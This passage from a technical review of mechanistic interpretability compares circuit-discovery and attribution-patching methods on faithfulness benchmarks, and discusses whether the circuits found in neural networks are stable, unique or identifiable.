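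One team's best entry combined existing methods by averaging the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. It had the highest CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 (2.43) and tied for the highest in Qwen2.5 (1.88).

A second team kept EAP-IG but changed how it selected edges. An edge's score could be positive on some prompts and negative on others, so the team resampled the prompts and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. It also reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. These changes lowered CMD to 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen2.5. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, however, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

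The remaining team scored complete paths from input to output. Its CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen2.5. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best, because the results depended on the metric. They did not compare running times, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested.

Several later methods improve on the 2025 baselines, but not all on the same metric. *Matryoshka attribution* clearly leads on CPR, but its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, so this lead is little evidence of how closely they reproduce the model's behaviour.

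Zhang and Wang applied their multi-step second-order correction to single edges in six combinations of model and task. The correction had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both EAP and EAP-IG in five of the six. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5, its CMD was 0.027, compared with 0.070 for EAP-IG. The exception was the indirect-object task in Gemma 2, where the correction had a CPR of 2.15 and EAP-IG had 3.29.

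**Relevance patching.** Arora and colleagues tested relevance patching on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 and describe it as the best-performing method. Their CMD results give a more modest picture:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
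| Relevance patching | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Relevance patching has the same average score as plain EAP, and Arora and colleagues report only the best of the variants they tried. Relevance patching does clearly better only on the challenging science questions. The first two tasks don't distinguish the methods, since all three score within 0.01 of perfect.

These results are compatible with the large gains from relevance patching in the previous section. There, the method selected single MLP neurons or estimated effects on MLP outputs, whereas here it ranked edges between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark's main results all concern such large components, so they are weak evidence about which method to use for neurons.

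### Order, size and faithfulness

A researcher might want scores to estimate the size of each component's effect, rank the components, or find a faithful circuit. A method can do one of these well and another badly. For example, dividing all of a method's estimates by four would make the sizes badly wrong but wouldn't change the ranking or any circuit chosen from it.

In real models, attribution patching can also estimate the sizes of effects poorly but rank them fairly well. For factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and Wang found that its average error on the five most influential heads was 52% of the range of true effects, but its ranking of all the heads had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking. This means that about 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order, since the Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

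On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error but left the Kendall correlation at 0.35. On the same task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had an error of 18% but still found 19 of the 20 most influential heads. EAP, the edge version of attribution patching, produced circuits with a CMD of 0.03.

More accurate estimates of effect size help when they change whether a component is included in a circuit. Zhang and Wang gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 42. Their five-step correction cut the error from 44% to 23% and raised the overlap with the five truly most influential heads from 70% to 83%.

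However, accurate effect sizes do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Exact patching measures each edge's own effect directly, yet its circuits in Qwen2.5 had a CMD of 0.49. The small number of examples may partly explain this, but even perfect measurements can produce an unfaithful circuit, because some components, like h2 in the running example, matter only once another is removed.

GIM, by contrast, finds circuits well but usually gives worse estimates for the strongest single heads. Zhang and Wang treat accuracy for components and faithfulness for edges as separate goals, which seems the right way to read the two results.

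Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring the overlap between two circuits is no substitute for measuring their faithfulness, since a circuit can share most of its edges with a good one and still lack an essential connection. The relevant test for a claim about a circuit is to intervene on the whole circuit, and for a claim about one neuron it is to actually patch that neuron.

### Comparisons still missing

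Several of the leading methods do not seem to have been tested against each other on the same task and type of component:

- **Relevance patching and the second-order correction.** On the benchmark's edges, Arora and colleagues report results only for Llama 3.1, and Zhang and Wang only for the other models. In their main comparison of errors, Zhang and Wang leave out relevance patching because it works with different components.
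- **Relevance patching and AtP\*.** Zhang and Wang tested AtP* on attention heads in Pythia-410M, but not relevance patching.
- **Relevance patching and Guided-AP.** Both apply to single MLP neurons. Researchers have tested relevance patching by the circuits it selects, and Guided-AP by its errors on individual neurons.

The benchmark results for relevance patching and *Matryoshka attribution* are also hard to compare, because one is a CMD for a single model and the other is an average CPR. A fair comparison on single neurons would be relatively simple. Researchers could patch a random sample of MLP neurons, compare each method's estimates with the measured effects, and test the circuits each method selects on the same prompts.

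## Whether an influence score identifies a unique mechanism

Even with exact measurements of every intervention's effect, a researcher would have to turn them into a short account of how the network reaches its answer, and more than one account may fit.

This can happen even in the running example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2). Suppose h1 and h2 are always equal, both 0 on some inputs and both 1 on others. Then a circuit that keeps only h1, only h2, or both gives the right output on every input, with any removed neuron set to zero. When both neurons are 1, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. If a circuit only has to reproduce the output, these effects give no reason to prefer one of the three circuits.

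Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of neural networks and ask whether only one explanation passes the usual tests.

### An exhaustive search in small networks

They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

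A full explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network, and researchers can look for either first. Méloux and colleagues started with the location. They listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output and kept those that still classified all the validation examples correctly with the rest of the network deleted. They then went through each remaining subnetwork layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. For example, if a neuron holds 0, 1 or 2 when none, one or both inputs are on, it could represent OR with a threshold between 0 and 1, or AND with a threshold between 1 and 2. The search followed each interpretation through the later layers and dropped it if any neuron there fit no gate.

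The XOR network had 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had 536 interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

To start with the algorithm, one proposes a way of computing XOR, such as "at least one input is on, but not both", and looks for neurons that hold the intermediate results. The test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the algorithm on one input, but give one intermediate variable the value it has on another input.
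2. Patch the matching neurons in the network in the same way.
3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the same network. All 159 passed every such test, and each algorithm had at least one.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

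The XOR network has one set of weights and performs one computation, but it has more than one simplified description. The circuit counts need careful reading because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two, and a circuit passes if it classifies correctly, even if its exact output differs from the network's. The 159 placements are stronger evidence because they passed a stricter test. Choosing the smallest explanation did not single out one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

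### From Scar to Simba in pre-trained models

Yavuz looked for the same ambiguity in language models. His second study follows a demonstration by the company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Using three smaller models and his own groups of neurons, Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires.

One of Yavuz's questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as the killer of Simba's father. For each such question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. He replaced each subset's activations at the last token with those from a prompt containing only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted the answer as flipped if the logit for "Simba"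 rose above the logit for "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* question | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Smallest flipping subset, range over all questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

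Changing the values of 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, so the selected groups clearly matter. But changing only some of a group's 12 values is usually enough to flip the answer, and often either of two separate parts of the group is sufficient.

Two separate subsets of neurons can each flip the answer without being two mechanisms. In these groups, a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. Suppose each of six neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.8 and the effects add up. If the difference starts at 2, any three neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the six can be split into two sets that each flip it. If it starts at 4.5, all six are needed. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the starting difference changes.

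Yavuz's results fit this account. He found separate flipping subsets for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with an original logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger difference. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. He identified the separate subsets by their logits and did not check what text the model would generate. He did generate text for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, using four of the four-neuron subsets. Each produced "Simba", but all four shared the same two neurons.

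Part of the effect also comes from disruption. Patching the neurons with activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba lowered the logit difference by 85–92%.

### Exact effects vary from prompt to prompt

The groups in Yavuz's second study worked on rewordings of their own question but had little effect on other questions. A circuit for a whole task has to average over such differences between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured these differences by calculating the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean, as with effects of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on three prompts. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

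The exact effects vary because a component's effect depends on the other activations, as with h2 in the running example, and those activations differ from prompt to prompt. This variation is not measurement error, so an average may not describe any single prompt.

To see how this variation affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 datasets by sampling their prompts with replacement, and ran circuit discovery on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over three tasks and three models was 0.56, which is what two circuits of 100 edges each would score if they shared about 72. With freshly generated or reworded prompts, the average was about 0.8.

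The settings also affected which circuit was found. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant's circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.07 with the median circuit of the seven variants tested. However, all seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether circuits that match the model well would also disagree.

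Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit may be unstable, changing between datasets, because there are too few prompts or the estimates are noisy. More data or better estimates could reduce this instability. Non-identifiability means that several explanations pass the same tests even with unlimited data, so more prompts will not help.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

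The size of the units also affects what we can learn from a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks with circuits of single MLP neurons, across six tasks and five models. The researchers selected the top-scoring 10% of units on each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected on at least half of its prompts.

They then asked whether each task's circuit was consistent, meaning that it covers most of what matters on each prompt, and specific, meaning that zeroing it harms the task more than zeroing another task's circuit does.

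| | Heads and blocks: EAP-IG | Heads and blocks: relevance patching | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's units that are in the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific, because different tasks' circuits shared many MLP blocks and zeroing a whole block removes everything it does for any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

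The low consistency of neurons is partly due to the 10% cut-off, which amounts to at least 22,000 neurons per prompt in these models. Many of them probably have effects so small that their order easily changes. Zeroing the few neurons that recurred lowered accuracy on most tasks far more than zeroing random neurons did. On the indirect-object task, however, zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Using learned features instead of neurons does not seem to help much, since circuits of features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

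The two scoring methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with a Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. With EAP-IG alone, the circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so the method affected these circuits more than the task did.

### Can different circuits perform one computation?

Two circuits might share few edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and should predict the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They used ACDC, which tests edges with real patches, to extract three circuits per condition in each of five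 Pythia models, 75 in total.

The circuits differed between bands, but they differed almost as much between repeated runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, the Jaccard index averaged 0.37 between bands and 0.39 within a band. Bayat Makou and colleagues give several reasons to think that the computation was nevertheless the same:

- Edges found for only one band helped on all bands. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the edges common to every condition raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and 73 points on the others.
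- In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as the full circuits.
- Patching the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band made the output follow that prompt at least 94% of the time, again except in the smallest model. Patches within a band did no better.

They also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms, which makes the transfer results much more convincing. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the models. In those models, circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

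The patching result is weaker evidence because it comes from the layer where patching worked best, which was near the end of both models (layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B). The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, so two different mechanisms would both pass the patching test if they wrote the answer in the same form.

The shared edges are better evidence for a common mechanism. Removing any one circuit also left accuracy at or near zero, so there was no sign of a second complete circuit outside it. On this task, many of the circuits therefore look like variations on one core. A shorter replication on subject-verb agreement found the same broad transfer, but neither experiment tests single neurons. A shared core also does not show which algorithm describes it best, so the result narrows but does not remove the problem that Méloux and colleagues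 found in small networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues advise against treating a single circuit as the mechanism.

They also warn about a common way of testing circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of a component once any of its edges is in the circuit. For the set of edges common to all conditions, this looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 points, which hid how incomplete the set was.

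### Making circuits more stable

The simplest remedy is to report how much a circuit changes when the dataset is resampled. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling at least 100 times and reporting the average Jaccard index, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own experiments averaged only 0.56.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and build stability into the selection. Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm:

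1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
3. Keep a component if, with 99.9% confidence, its chance of selection is above a threshold τ, such as 0.95.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

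A changed example can affect a run only if it is not deleted. All r changed examples are deleted with probability pʳ, so a component's chance of selection can shift by at most 1 − pʳ. If that chance started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95, deleting 60% of the examples in each run protects against one change, and deleting 90% protects against five.

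Anani and colleagues state that the decision to keep the component stays the same, but this argument guarantees only that its chance of selection stays above 50%. Suppose an algorithm selects a neuron whenever at least one of six particular images remains. If each image has a 60% chance of being deleted, the neuron has a 95.3% chance of being selected, which passes the threshold. Removing one of those images from the dataset lowers the chance to 92.2%, which is still a large majority but below the threshold.

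On the indirect-object task, certified circuits in GPT-2 small matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges. The image results are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, a gap too large for the circuits to be faithful copies of the model. Each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%.

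A stable circuit may not be the only one that works. In the running example with two equal neurons, an algorithm that breaks ties in favour of h1 would always select h1, although h2 would work equally well.

*Beyond Patching* tries to make scores depend less on the wording of prompts. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights and needs no contrast prompts to calculate the scores. It averages the gradients over five wordings of each of 100 prompts. It then applies singular value decomposition to the gradients for each layer's attention heads, and separately to those for the MLP matrices, to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. A head or matrix scores highly if it has a large share of those directions and the gradients in its group agree across prompts.

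On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small, the method ranked attention heads about as well as EAP and its variants. For the indirect-object task, its top ten heads and EAP-IG's top ten all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods start from different information. But the method does not score single neurons, and the researchers describe its directions as "interpretive lenses rather than guaranteed mediators".

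### Causal abstraction as a stricter standard

A circuit test checks whether part of the network reproduces the output, while causal abstraction tests whether a simpler algorithm describes what happens inside the network. The result must be the same whether we translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and then run the algorithm's next step, or let the network compute that step and then translate. This must also hold under interventions, which researchers test with interchange interventions.

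In the example with two equal neurons, the interchange test rejects two of the three circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. Suppose the proposed algorithm has one variable v, which is 0 or 1, and its output is y = v. If h1 alone holds v, patching h1 from 1 to 0 should change y from 1 to 0. But y stays at 1 because h2 is still active, so the test rejects h1 alone, and it rejects h2 alone for the same reason. Patching both neurons together changes y to 0, as predicted.

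It still leaves two perfect locations for the variable, one in each layer. The middle neuron m is 1 when v is 0 and 0 when v is 1, so patching m also gives the predicted output every time. A network can have many more such alternatives, as the 159 placements in the XOR network show.

Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange tests apply only part of the theory. Full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for every state of the network and requires a causal justification for anything left out. Here, the algorithm would have to describe all three neurons, with h1 and h2 jointly holding v and m passing on the opposite of v. The two placements would then be parts of one explanation.

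Méloux and colleagues consider this a promising direction, but they have not shown that it leaves only one explanation in general. They mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The full standard would also be hard to apply to a language model, because someone has to propose the algorithm first and there is no systematic way to choose candidates.

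Whether a unique mechanism is worth finding depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change an answer from "Scar" to "Simba" can use any of the subsets that flip it. Someone who wants to reliably remove a behaviour needs to know about the alternatives, because h2 still produces the same output after h1 is deleted.
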